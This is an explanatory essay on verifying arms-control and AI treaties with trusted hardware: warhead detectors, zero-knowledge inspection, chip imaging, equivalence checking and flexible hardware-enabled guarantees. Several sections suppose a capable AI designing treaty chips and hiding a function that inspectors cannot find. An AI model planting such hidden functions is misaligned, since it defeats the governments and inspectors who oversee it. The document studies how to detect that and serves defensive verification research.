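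The partners also rehearsed an inspection in 2010. British officials at the Atomic Weapons Establishment played hosts from the invented country of Torland, and Norwegians played inspectors from Luvania. According to a presentation by the UK government (2012), the hosts insisted on supplying and operating the equipment themselves but agreed to random selection. The hosts would not say how the warhead container was built, so the Norwegians could not judge whether their seals or the radiation detector would work on it. The inspectors also knew too little about the building to rule out a trick. Although Britain and Norway are close allies, the inspectors left without a workable inspection plan.

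Norway and the United Kingdom describe their device as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection for several reasons. Delegates from 13 other countries attended a 2011 workshop in London, where participants widely agreed that equipment all parties could trust still needed major development. This is so hard to achieve because every party has to be satisfied that the equipment performs its agreed tasks "and nothing else", as the two governments put it.

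### A detector built on a 1970s processor

Most designers of information barriers said they wanted simplicity, but few achieved it. Kütt and Glaser reviewed the earlier prototypes in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019). One American system needed five computers, and its successor used one that ran a version of Windows XP. Glaser told Princeton Engineering that someone always adds "a bell and a whistle" until no one completely understands the device.

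Kütt and Glaser used the Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, traced its whole circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors.

The detector contains a crystal that flashes when a gamma ray hits it, and the brightness of the flash indicates the ray's energy. The computer records 262,144 rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them into twelve broad bands of energy. It compares the counts with a template, a measurement of a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. For each band, the computer calculates (*M* − *T*)²/*T*, where *M* is the measured count and *T* is the template's count, and it adds up the twelve results. If the template has 20,000 counts in a band, a measurement of 20,200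 adds 2 to the total and a measurement of 21,000 adds 50. Chance differences between identical objects should produce a total of roughly a dozen, and Kütt and Glaser provisionally set the passing limit at 100.

The researchers had no warheads, so they used a cobalt source as the genuine item and the same source with a little caesium added as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the totals clearly differed. The whole program is about 4,000 bytes, short enough for an engineer to check every instruction.

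The 6502 has so few transistors and so little processing power that it leaves very little room for a hidden function. Its age is a separate protection, because the engineers who designed it in the 1970s could hardly have planted a function to defeat an inspection device invented forty years later.

The inspectors would still have to confirm that the chip was a 6502 and not a modern imitation in an old case. Kütt and Glaser suggest comparing X-ray images of the chip with the known layout, or finding a way to confirm its age. The rest of the device needs checking too, including the circuit that turns flashes into numbers. The device also has to store the template, which contains the information the host wants to protect. Kütt and Glaser are considering punched cards, which would make the stored data easier to control. The designs are public, the device costs about $250 to build, and Glaser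 has invited others to simplify it further or defeat it.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

All of these devices record the secret and are designed to hide it afterward. In 2012, Glaser and colleagues proposed an inspection method that never records it. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

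The method can be explained with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets in private. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts those too. If the totals match and the buckets started out equal, the bags held the same number. Bob still doesn't know that number, because he never learned how many marbles were already in the buckets. If the bags differed, Alice could have prepared one uneven pair to hide the difference, but the trick would have only a one-in-ten chance of working, because Bob would have to leave that pair until last.

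With warheads, neutrons replace the marbles. Glaser (2015) set out the steps of a version that he, Barak and Goldston published in 2014. Both sides start with a reference warhead that the inspectors accept as genuine. The inspectors might have picked it at random from a deployed missile, where a state has little reason to keep a dummy. The host claims that a second item is identical.

The host privately prepares two identical arrays of neutron detectors. It knows how many neutrons will pass through a genuine warhead and reach each detector, so it preloads each detector with the count needed to bring its total to an agreed figure (5,000 in the simulations). The inspectors then choose at random which array goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the test item. A neutron source irradiates both items, and the inspectors read every detector.

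Suppose each array has three detectors, and that the host has removed some material from the test item in the path of the second.

| Detector | Secret preload | Neutrons through genuine warhead | Final reading | Neutrons through altered item | Final reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,200 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 4,100 | 900 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 5,600 |
| 3 | 600 | 4,400 | 5,000 | 4,400 | 5,000 |

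A genuine warhead produces a total of 5,000 neutron counts at every detector, so the inspectors learn nothing about its design. The altered item produces 5,600 at the second detector. Neutron counts vary by chance, but the typical variation in a total of 5,000 is about 70 (the square root of 5,000), so a difference of 600 is unmistakable.

That variation could reveal secret information. If the host preloaded exactly 4,100 every time, readings at the second detector would vary by only about 30, the square root of 900, and after enough repetitions the inspectors could infer the 900. The host can prevent this by also varying the preloads at random, so that every detector shows the same scatter. Davinroy, in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, quotes Goldston's summary that "the noise carries no information".

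A dishonest host could prepare one array to suit the real warhead and the other to suit the fake. This works if the inspectors happen to put each array behind the matching item, but if they swap them, both arrays show discrepancies. The inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching the fake in one round, and about a 97 per cent chance over five (1 − 1/2⁵). A failed attempt would also expose the host's secret, because the discrepancies partly show how the fake differs from the real weapon. Glaser told Davinroy that this gives hosts a reason not to try.

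The 2012 version hid the counts differently. Its detectors started from random values and wrapped round from 7 to 0, so a detector that started at 5 and gained 4 would read 1. In computer simulations, it detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the replacement of the plutonium with lead or plutonium dioxide. Sébastien Philippe of Princeton and colleagues have since compared real objects in the laboratory without revealing their structure, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

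The protocol removes the need to hide the data, but the inspectors still have to trust the detectors. Glaser expected hosts to insist on using their own electronics, so he and his colleagues turned to detectors that have none. These detectors use a fluid full of tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. Inspectors would find a tube of fluid much easier to check than a circuit board.

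### The record after more than thirty years

Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that nobody had successfully demonstrated a viable information barrier in about thirty years of research. The host had to be willing to let the device measure secret items, and the inspector had to have high confidence in the result. No device had met both conditions. Mayhew and colleagues were slightly more positive in April 2026, calling some of the systems "somewhat mature", but they noted that no treaty has ever used one.

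Politics partly explains this record. No treaty has required states to inspect individual warheads in this way, so no government has had to choose between an imperfect device and no agreement. Some of the prototypes might have been good enough for a government that badly wanted a treaty. Cankaya, who works on verifying AI treaties, is more pessimistic. His *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* cites a review which found that there is still no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. He concludes that AI treaties should not rely on jointly trusted chips, and he has proposed a way to monitor data centres without them.

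Since 2020, some of the work on nuclear verification has also moved away from measuring warheads. Mayhew and colleagues describe the Warhead Passport, a system in which states declare where their warheads are, and sensors and seals confirm that none leaves the monitored sites. It never tests whether a declared warhead is real. Glaser (2023) studied how inspectors might confirm that a place contains no warheads, which should be easier because an object that isn't a weapon contains fewer secrets. Under New START, the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors already used neutron detectors to check objects that the host had declared non-nuclear. The detectors can find plutonium but are little use for highly enriched uranium, which emits very few neutrons.

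New START has expired with nothing to replace it. *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative* (Nicholas, 2023) reports that the US government still pays for research and training in case negotiations resume. A United Nations group of technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament should start work in 2027.

### Designers who were equals

The people who designed these devices were no cleverer than those who had to check them. American, Russian, British and Norwegian engineers could all understand one another's circuits, so a ban on black boxes was a reasonable demand. They could do the design check but struggled with the conformity check, because they could not be sure that the unit beside the warhead matched the design they had studied.

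If a superintelligent AI designed the device, engineers on both sides might not understand most of it. Random selection would still help expose a host that tampered with a few units, but it would not help expose a hidden function in the shared design, like the one in Consensus-1.

Governments would also find it hard to make other treaty devices as simple as Kütt and Glaser's detector. Its Apple IIe can register at most about 20,000 gamma rays a second, which is plenty for inspecting a warhead. Devices that monitor a data centre's cables may have to handle billions of bits a second, and an enforcement chip itself has to be an advanced processor.

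The argument for using old chips applies better here. A chip made before advanced AI existed cannot contain a function that such an AI planted, so governments might build some of their monitoring equipment from old stock. They would have to write the software themselves and accept the risk that an AI had found an accidental flaw in the chip that people had missed for decades.

The zero-knowledge protocol doesn't require anyone to trust its inventor, because the inspectors make the random choice themselves and can calculate by hand their chance of being fooled. An AI could propose a procedure like this, and people could check the reasoning, much as they can check a factorisation by multiplying. The physical assumptions, such as that nobody can alter the detectors after the inspectors have chosen, would be harder to check, because a cleverer designer may know of ways to violate them that people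 have not considered.

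## Finished chips and blueprints that nobody may understand

The 1970s processor in Kütt and Glaser's warhead detector has 4,237 transistors. Blackwell, an AI processor that Nvidia introduced in 2024, has 208 billion, about 49 million times as many. Its transistors sit on two pieces of silicon, each roughly 800 square millimetres. The finest wires are about 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) apart, and parts of each transistor are less than 10 nanometres wide. An enforcement chip that also had to do an AI processor's ordinary work would probably be about as complex as Blackwell.

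A chip's final blueprint is its layout, a computer file that gives the shape and position of everything the factory should make. Inspectors have to compare the finished chip with this file for the conformity check, and work out what the file describes for the design check.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared electron-microscope images of four real chips with their layouts. The chips came from four manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres), and even the newest is far behind a current AI processor. Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate, so the team had both the chips and the original files.

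The researchers couldn't add anything to a finished chip, so Moos altered the files. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, his colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. Each chip differed from its altered file in ten places, all involving standard cells, which are small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. In four places, the chip had a working cell where the file showed only filler, as if a factory had added something. In the other six, the chip had a different cell from the one in the file.

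The cells lie at the bottom of the chip, so the team milled and etched away the silicon from the back to reach them. They took several thousand pictures, which software stitched together, corrected for distortion and aligned with the layout. A program looked for added cells by searching the filler areas for the bright spots made by vertical metal connections, which only working cells have. It looked for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference picture of that cell type.

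| Chip generation | Cells examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and the software took only two to five hours per chip. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Added cells were easier to find than replaced ones because a working cell looks very different from filler, while two working cells can look much alike in a noisy picture. Dirt caused many of the false alarms, and on the smallest chip a single hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells.

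Puschner told Ruhr University Bochum that the results gave cause for "cautious optimism", which seems fair. The team did not use a clean room or a microscope designed for chips, and either would probably have improved the results. The researchers have published their images and software so that others can try to do better.

Checking an AI processor would take much more work. The 28-nanometre chip has an area of just under one square millimetre and took 36 hours to photograph. At that rate, Blackwell's 1,600 square millimetres would take one microscope nearly seven years, or 100 microscopes about 25 days, and its smaller features would need sharper pictures, which take longer. The 28-nanometre chip also produced about one false alarm for every 4,000 cells. If an AI processor has ten billion cells, a rough guess from its transistor count, the same rate would give about 2.5 million false alarms.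 An inspector who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 7,000 hours.

The pictures also covered only the layer of cells, so they would not have shown a change to the wiring above it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that modern chips can have up to 100 layers. They suggest that inspectors could save time by stripping many copies of a chip down to different layers and scanning them in parallel. This would be expensive and use up more chips. Inspectors could also scan only the most important component, such as a security module, but they would then learn nothing about the rest of the chip.

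Since the method destroys every chip it examines, inspectors could use it only on a random sample, as with the spare warhead detectors. They could not use it to check a chip going into a data centre.

### Looking inside without breaking the chip

X-rays can pass through a chip without destroying it, but no existing lens can focus them sharply enough to show a transistor. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland use ptychography instead. They move the sample through an X-ray beam in tiny steps and record the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step. Because the illuminated spots overlap, a computer can work out the structure that best fits all the patterns.

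*The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes using a version of this technique on chips from a 16-nanometre process. The X-rays penetrate only about 30 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), so the researchers tilt and rotate the chip to avoid sending the beam through its full width. As a test, they put a small flaw into the design file for one wiring layer. The mismatch was immediately obvious when they compared the file with the X-ray image.

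It took them 60 hours to image an area 40 micrometres wide at a resolution of 19 nanometres. A Blackwell chip has room for about a million such areas, and imaging them all at that speed would take nearly 7,000 years. Levi and Aeppli call a full scan at the highest resolution impractical and recommend zooming in on areas of interest. They expect better equipment to increase the flow of X-rays by a factor of 10,000 one day. If scanning sped up by the same factor, imaging the whole chip would take about eight months.

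The resolution of X-ray chip imaging has improved faster than the amount of chip it can cover. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports images of a chip with a resolution of 4 nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new X-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips* says the chip was an AMD Ryzen processor made with a 7-nanometre process, and that the images were sharp enough to show the structure of its transistors. But the sample, which the researchers had cut out of the chip with an ion beam, was less than 5 micrometres across, and collecting the data took 40 hours. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) says an upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory reduce that to one hour. Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2025) still gave the resolution as 4 nanometres in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging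 of Microchips using Ptychography*.

In USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024), Levi says that after a few upgrades there would be "no real barrier" to offering even sharper imaging as a service. He may be right, but inspectors looking for a hidden function also need to image the whole chip, because they don't know where to zoom in.

These images require a synchrotron, a large machine that produces intense X-rays by bending the path of very fast electrons. Few countries have one, and inspectors would have to trust the machine and its software. A laboratory instrument would be easier for each government to build and run for itself, but commercial X-ray instruments typically resolve only 300 nanometres to one micrometre. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, resolved details of 75 to 80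 nanometres with a modified electron microscope at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a chip in just over ten hours, compared with about 240 hours for their previous detector. But the chip came from a 130-nanometre process, and they had thinned it to six layers of circuitry.

Infrared inspection is much cheaper but shows much less. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a lightly modified digital camera can photograph the lowest metal layers through the back of a suitably packaged chip, even one already soldered into a finished product (Huang, 2023, *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*). The pictures show features of around a micrometre, far larger than a modern transistor.

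Even a blurred picture of a chip can rule out some hidden functions. Huang's blog post *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026) examines the memory of the Baochip-1x, a 22-nanometre chip whose source code is partly public. If nobody inspected the chip, he writes, a designer could hide several kilobytes of memory that respond only to a secret sequence, and a software search would almost certainly miss them. That is about enough memory to hold the whole program of Kütt and Glaser's warhead detector. An infrared picture can't show single bits, but it shows every block of memory, because each block needs bulky supporting circuits. Anyone can count the blocks and compare them with the source code. Huang concludes that a determined attacker might still hide a few dozen bytes, and that inspectors could examine anything suspicious with an electron microscope.

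Cankaya warns that some alterations may leave almost no visible trace, even under an electron microscope.

### The circuit that nobody designed

Even a perfect image shows only what is on the chip. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex presented a circuit that he could not fully explain, although it had been open to inspection from the start. He describes it in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997).

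The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000, producing a steady 5 volts for one and zero for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but Thompson provided none, and many people thought it could not be done. Each component reacts within a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while each wave lasts a tenth of a millisecond or a full millisecond, tens of thousands of times longer.

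He used a chip whose components, called cells, can be rewired by software. The experiment used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, and a string of 1,800 ones and zeros set what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. A computer began with 50 random strings. It loaded each onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones and scored how well the output separated them. It then produced a new set of 50 by mixing pairs of strings, favouring those with high scores, and making a few random changes.

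The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By about generation 4,100, the behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and Thompson took his final circuit from generation 5,000. The run took two to three weeks.

To find out which cells the circuit needed, he first traced every path to the output. Only about half the cells and wires lay on such a path. He then held cells at constant values, keeping each change if the circuit still worked. He couldn't do this to the last 32 cells without making the circuit perform worse.

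Some of those 32 cells had no connected path to the output, so according to the circuit diagram they could have no effect. But holding them at a constant value made the circuit less reliable. One mattered a great deal, although no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic effects.

The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It had evolved at around 31°C, and it began to make mistakes when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. After another 100 generations of evolution, it worked perfectly there.

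Later analysis explained part of the mechanism. The unconnected cells lay beside important signal paths and seemed to alter the timing of the signals. But neither a digital simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate components ever worked. The circuit also appeared completely inactive during each input pulse, yet it responded correctly to the pulse's length within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending. The analysts suspected a slow build-up of electrical charge somewhere in the chip but could not confirm it.

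Engineers would worry that such an odd circuit might work for months and then suddenly fail. The analysts did not fully understand the circuit, but they showed that every pulse reset its logic to the same state, which made a slow drift into failure very unlikely. An auditor may therefore be able to establish something useful about a design without understanding all of it.

Thompson's evolved circuit was hard to understand because he had deliberately imposed no rules on its structure, not because it was designed to deceive anyone. Human designers divide a circuit into parts, limit how the parts can affect one another, and build larger parts from smaller ones because, as Thompson points out, the design would otherwise be unmanageable. Governments could require an AI designer to follow the same rules, though the resulting circuits would be somewhat slower or larger. They would also have to check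 that the parts really were as separate as they looked. An auditor relying on a wiring diagram of Thompson's circuit would have dismissed some of the necessary cells as harmless leftovers.

### Circuits designed by AI

Engineers already use AI designs that they cannot fully explain. In December 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton and their colleagues published a method for designing the radio-frequency parts of wireless chips, including the small metal structures that guide and combine high-frequency signals. Engineers usually start from familiar shapes and adjust them. The Princeton group trained a neural network to predict how almost any pattern of metal would respond to radio waves, and a search program used the predictions to find patterns with the desired response. The process takes minutes. The resulting structures can outperform conventional designs, but they look random, and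 Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them. He has also said that the AI still makes mistakes that human designers have to correct.

These metal patterns are easier to audit than they look. A piece of metal has no memory, so a password or a date can't change how it behaves. If engineers measure its response at every relevant frequency, they know nearly everything about how it will behave, even if they don't understand its shape. They could still miss a response at a frequency they didn't think to test. The transistors connected to the metal need separate checks.

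A processor has memory, so its behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it was switched on. AI has helped to design processors for years. In 2022, Nvidia's engineers reported that their Hopper processors contained nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits. The AI had learned to arrange the logic in adders and similar arithmetic circuits, and one of its adders was 25 per cent smaller than an equally fast one produced by a standard design tool.

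A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences went much further in 2023, reporting that an AI system had designed a whole processor in under five hours. The system worked from examples of inputs and correct outputs, without a human-written description of the circuit. The finished chip could run Linux at roughly the speed of an Intel processor from 1991.

### How engineers accept a design they have not drawn

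Before manufacture, engineers simulate a design by having a computer calculate what each part would do. Simulation lets them look at any signal inside the chip, but it is slow. Suppose a simulator runs 1,000 clock cycles a second, and the real chip will run two billion. Simulating one second of the chip's operation would then take about 23 days. Engineers therefore have to choose which situations to simulate, and a function triggered only by a rare input will probably not activate in any of them.

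Even accidental faults can escape this way. In 1994, Intel had to replace Pentium processors because a table used in division lacked several entries. The company estimated that a random division would give a wrong result about once in nine billion attempts. A designer who wanted to hide a fault could make it far rarer.

Simulators also simplify the physics. A standard digital simulator treats every signal as a one or a zero and includes only the connections in the diagram, so it could not reproduce Thompson's circuit. More detailed simulators calculate voltages and electromagnetic fields, but they are much slower and include only the effects their programmers thought of.

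Engineers then test the manufactured chips. These tests involve the chip's real physics, and a chip at full speed can run far more cases than a simulator. But factories test mainly for manufacturing faults, and they work out the correct responses from the design, so if the design contains a hidden function, a chip with that function will pass and a chip in which it is broken may fail. Testers also cover only the inputs and conditions they choose. Thompson's circuit, for example, passed every test at the temperature where it evolved.

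Engineers usually begin with a readable description of a circuit, written in a language much like computer code. Software turns this into a network of millions or billions of logic gates that nobody could read. A formal equivalence checker then tries to prove that the network behaves exactly as described for every possible input.

For example, suppose a circuit has three inputs, A, B and C, and the description says that the output should be 1 when at least two inputs are 1. One designer builds a circuit that checks each of the three pairs to see whether both inputs are 1. Another builds a circuit that checks whether A and B agree, outputs their shared value if they do, and otherwise outputs C. The circuits look different, but they give the same output for all eight combinations of inputs.

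A person can try all eight combinations, but an adder for two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many to try. The checker instead connects both versions to the same inputs and adds a gate that outputs 1 whenever their results differ. It then searches for an input that makes the gate output 1, using logical deductions that can each rule out enormous numbers of combinations. If it proves that no such input exists, the two versions always agree. For circuits with memory, the software also pairs up the memory elements in the two versions and proves that if all the pairs match at one tick of the clock, they will match at the next.

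Nvidia's AI-designed adders suit this method well. The readable description can be as short as "A plus B", which anyone can check, and the arrangement of gates can be as strange as the AI likes. If the AI had added a circuit that gave a wrong answer for one pair of numbers, the comparison would fail and the checker could report the pair. No realistic amount of testing could provide the same assurance.

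Equivalence checking has limits even when it succeeds. Like a digital simulator, it assumes that gates carry only ones and zeros and affect one another only through their wires. Inspectors also have to trust the checker, although rival governments could each write their own and compare the results. The checker compares only two descriptions of the logic, so inspectors need separate evidence about the physical chip. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned chip to its readable description among the remaining research challenges. For a large processor, inspectors would have to recover the gates and wiring from an imperfect image before they could run an equivalence checker.

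The most serious limit is that the checker accepts the readable description as correct. If the description contains a hidden function, the checker will confirm that the gates implement that function.

### When the suspect draws the blueprint

Puschner and colleagues assumed that someone might tamper with a chip at the factory or in transit, but not earlier. This is a sensible assumption for a company that designs its own chips and pays another firm to make them. The company knows its design and wants to find out whether the factory changed it.

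Governments with AI-designed treaty machinery would be in nearly the opposite position. Both could send inspectors to the factory, but the layout would come from an AI whose goals they could not confirm. Even if imaging improved until inspectors could match every transistor and wire to the layout with no false alarms, the governments would have the same problem as with the lock whose drawings included a third key. They would have ruled out sabotage by the factory or the other government, which is worth doing, but learned very little about the AI that designed the chip.

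Reverse engineering does not solve this problem. Levi expects X-ray imaging to let inspectors reconstruct a chip's circuit without destroying the chip. They could then work without the AI's files, but they would still have to understand the circuit.

The governments need a reference that did not come from the AI under suspicion. They can write one for an adder in a single line, and could probably write one for other small, well-understood parts, such as the circuit that checks a digital signature before software starts. Human engineers would write the description, the AI would find an efficient arrangement of gates, and an equivalence checker would compare the two. This check would work just as well if the AI were far more capable than the engineers, as long as the gates behaved like ordinary gates.

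Writing a reference for a whole enforcement chip is much harder. Somebody would have to describe in detail how the chip recognises a forbidden training run, and governments might want the AI's help because they did not know how to do this themselves. If the AI wrote a million-line description, a team of 100 people each reading 100 lines an hour could finish it in under three weeks, which governments could easily afford. But a designer much more capable than the readers might spread a hidden function across thousands of lines that each looked reasonable. Unless the AI also supplied a proof that simple, trusted software could check, the readers could report only that they had found nothing wrong.

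## A shared enforcement chip: flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

An enforcement chip would be easier to audit if the part that enforced the treaty were separate from the AI processor and much smaller. This is the main idea behind flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which grew out of a concept by David Dalrymple. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned three reports on them, published in April 2025. In the first, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain that rival states would ideally send in a neutral inspector who saw everything and reported only whether the other side had kept the rules. Since no inspector is trusted that much by both sides, they propose building one into the hardware.

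### The processor and its enclosure

Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) develops furthest a version in which this processor sits on the only path for data entering or leaving the enclosure. It encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. Auditors would not need to understand much about the AI chip, because it could work with other chips only through the guarantee processor. One promising place for the guarantee processor is the network card that connects AI chips to the rest of the data centre, a part that other manufacturers can already replace.

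Suppose a treaty limits how many calculations may go into training one AI model. Chip A performs 2,000 calculations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If B reported a single total of 3,000 and A added that to its own 2,000, the record would show 5,000 calculations instead of 3,000. Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip and attaches the whole list to any data it sends. When a list arrives, the processor copies the new entries and keeps the higher figure for any chip that appears on both lists. A's list now shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the data that chips normally exchange.

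A developer could cheat by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as ordinary outside data, which would reset the count of calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying outside data unless an auditor has vouched for it. If the limit is 10²⁶ calculations and the delay is three months, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ would need ten runs with nine delays between them, which would take more than two years.

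The enclosure stops the owner from cutting out the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure only reveals an intrusion afterwards, but a tamper-responding one detects it as it happens, for example when a drill breaks a fine mesh of wires in the wall. It then erases its secret keys or destroys the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest destroying the chip with methods such as a voltage surge or a layer of material that burns intensely. In the overview report, the self-destruct circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

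This enclosure is probably the weakest part of the design. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can likely defeat the best ones available today. A modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to release heat while keeping tools out. Chips also fail often, and every repair would give someone an excuse to open an enclosure. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones.

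### Five signatures out of seven

A guarantee processor would check the signatures on its software much as a phone does, except that several states, rather than one manufacturer, would hold the secret signing keys.

Suppose seven governments hold keys, the device requires five signatures, and the governments want to lower the training limit from 10²⁶ calculations to 10²⁵. Engineers write new firmware (the software built into the device) and send it to all seven. Each government that approves signs a short fingerprint of the file, which would change if anyone altered a single character. The device calculates the fingerprint itself and checks the signatures against the seven public keys in its memory.

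Suppose the file arrives with six signatures, but one is from a party that is not on the list and two are from the same party. The device ignores the unlisted party's signature and counts the two from the same party as one. That leaves four valid signatures, so it rejects the update. If a fifth listed party signs, it accepts. Petrie and Aarne's code for this is about twenty lines long, although it calls a longer program to check each signature.

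With five of seven signatures required, three refusals block an update because only four parties are left to sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the blocking number as the total minus the required signatures, which would be two here. That is one too few, because the five remaining parties could still approve the update.

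No party can block an update alone, which the United States and China would both find hard to accept. Any five parties could write a rule that slowed the type of chip a sixth party relied on. Since an update can also change the voting rules, they could remove the other two parties from the list of keyholders. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto, so their basic design requires a signature from every member of a small group of approvers.

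Owners might also refuse to install rules they disliked. To prevent this, each version of the firmware would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip without a current version would lock. But then a state with a veto could threaten to let everyone's chips lock. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers extend the existing version.

Extensions also create a loophole. In the group of seven, if two signatures were enough for an extension, the two parties that had opposed the lower limit could quietly keep the old one in force on their own chips. If an extension needed four signatures, at least two of the signers would also have signed the new version. But any four parties could then lock all the chips by refusing to sign anything. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's key in a secure device that will not sign conflicting versions, but they leave the details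 to future research.

### Reporting a violation or preventing it

FlexHEGs could support two kinds of agreement. In a verification agreement, owners can run whatever they like, and the device produces signed statements about what they ran. If a state breaks the rules or stops providing statements, the other states have to respond by some other means. In what Aarne and Petrie call a ruleset-based agreement, the device itself blocks forbidden computations.

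A verification agreement requires less of the hardware. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough, and the device doesn't need a way to disable the AI chip. Without one, a hidden off switch would be much easier to rule out. But a state can abandon the agreement overnight and put all its chips to forbidden use. Under a ruleset, it would have to break into its own chips or gradually manufacture new ones, which would give its rivals time to react. Some rules are also impossible to enforce on a chip. For example, a chip can't distinguish searching a program for flaws to repair from searching it for flaws to exploit.

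Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of when two rivals would keep to an agreement. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of losing the AI race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Suppose winning is worth *W*, the race ends in catastrophe with probability *c*, and the first to defect wins with probability *p* if there is no catastrophe. Defecting is then worth *W* × (1 − *c*) × *p*, and the agreement is stable if this is less than 1. With *W* at 1.5 and *c* at 10 per cent, a side gains by defecting only if *p* is above about 74 per cent. The result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can measure. For example, if winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to about 56 per cent.

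Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification agreements would probably be more stable than rulesets. Under a verification agreement, a state that detects a breach can respond immediately, which keeps the defector's advantage small. Under a ruleset, a state that has secretly found a flaw could unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked, then veto any change to the rules. Their argument is stronger if an AI designed the device, because an AI that had planted a hidden function would not have to search for a flaw.

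### The H20 dispute and the Chip Security Act

China and the United States have already argued about backdoors in an ordinary commercial chip. Nvidia designed the H20, a relatively weak AI processor, to comply with American limits on exports to China. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it expected to resume sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks and submit documents. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either.

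Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that a kill switch would give hackers a weakness to exploit. That is a sensible argument against adding one, but it gave Chinese engineers nothing they could check, and the full design of the H20 is a trade secret.

The lawmakers' main proposal was the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. It would require companies to verify where exported chips are and report any diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The article also reports that the bill does not require companies to build in tracking technology or remote shutdown. Companies could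 use facility inspections or their own attestations instead of location signals from the chip. But the bill also tells the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* notes, and Beijing could reasonably wonder what those safeguards might be.

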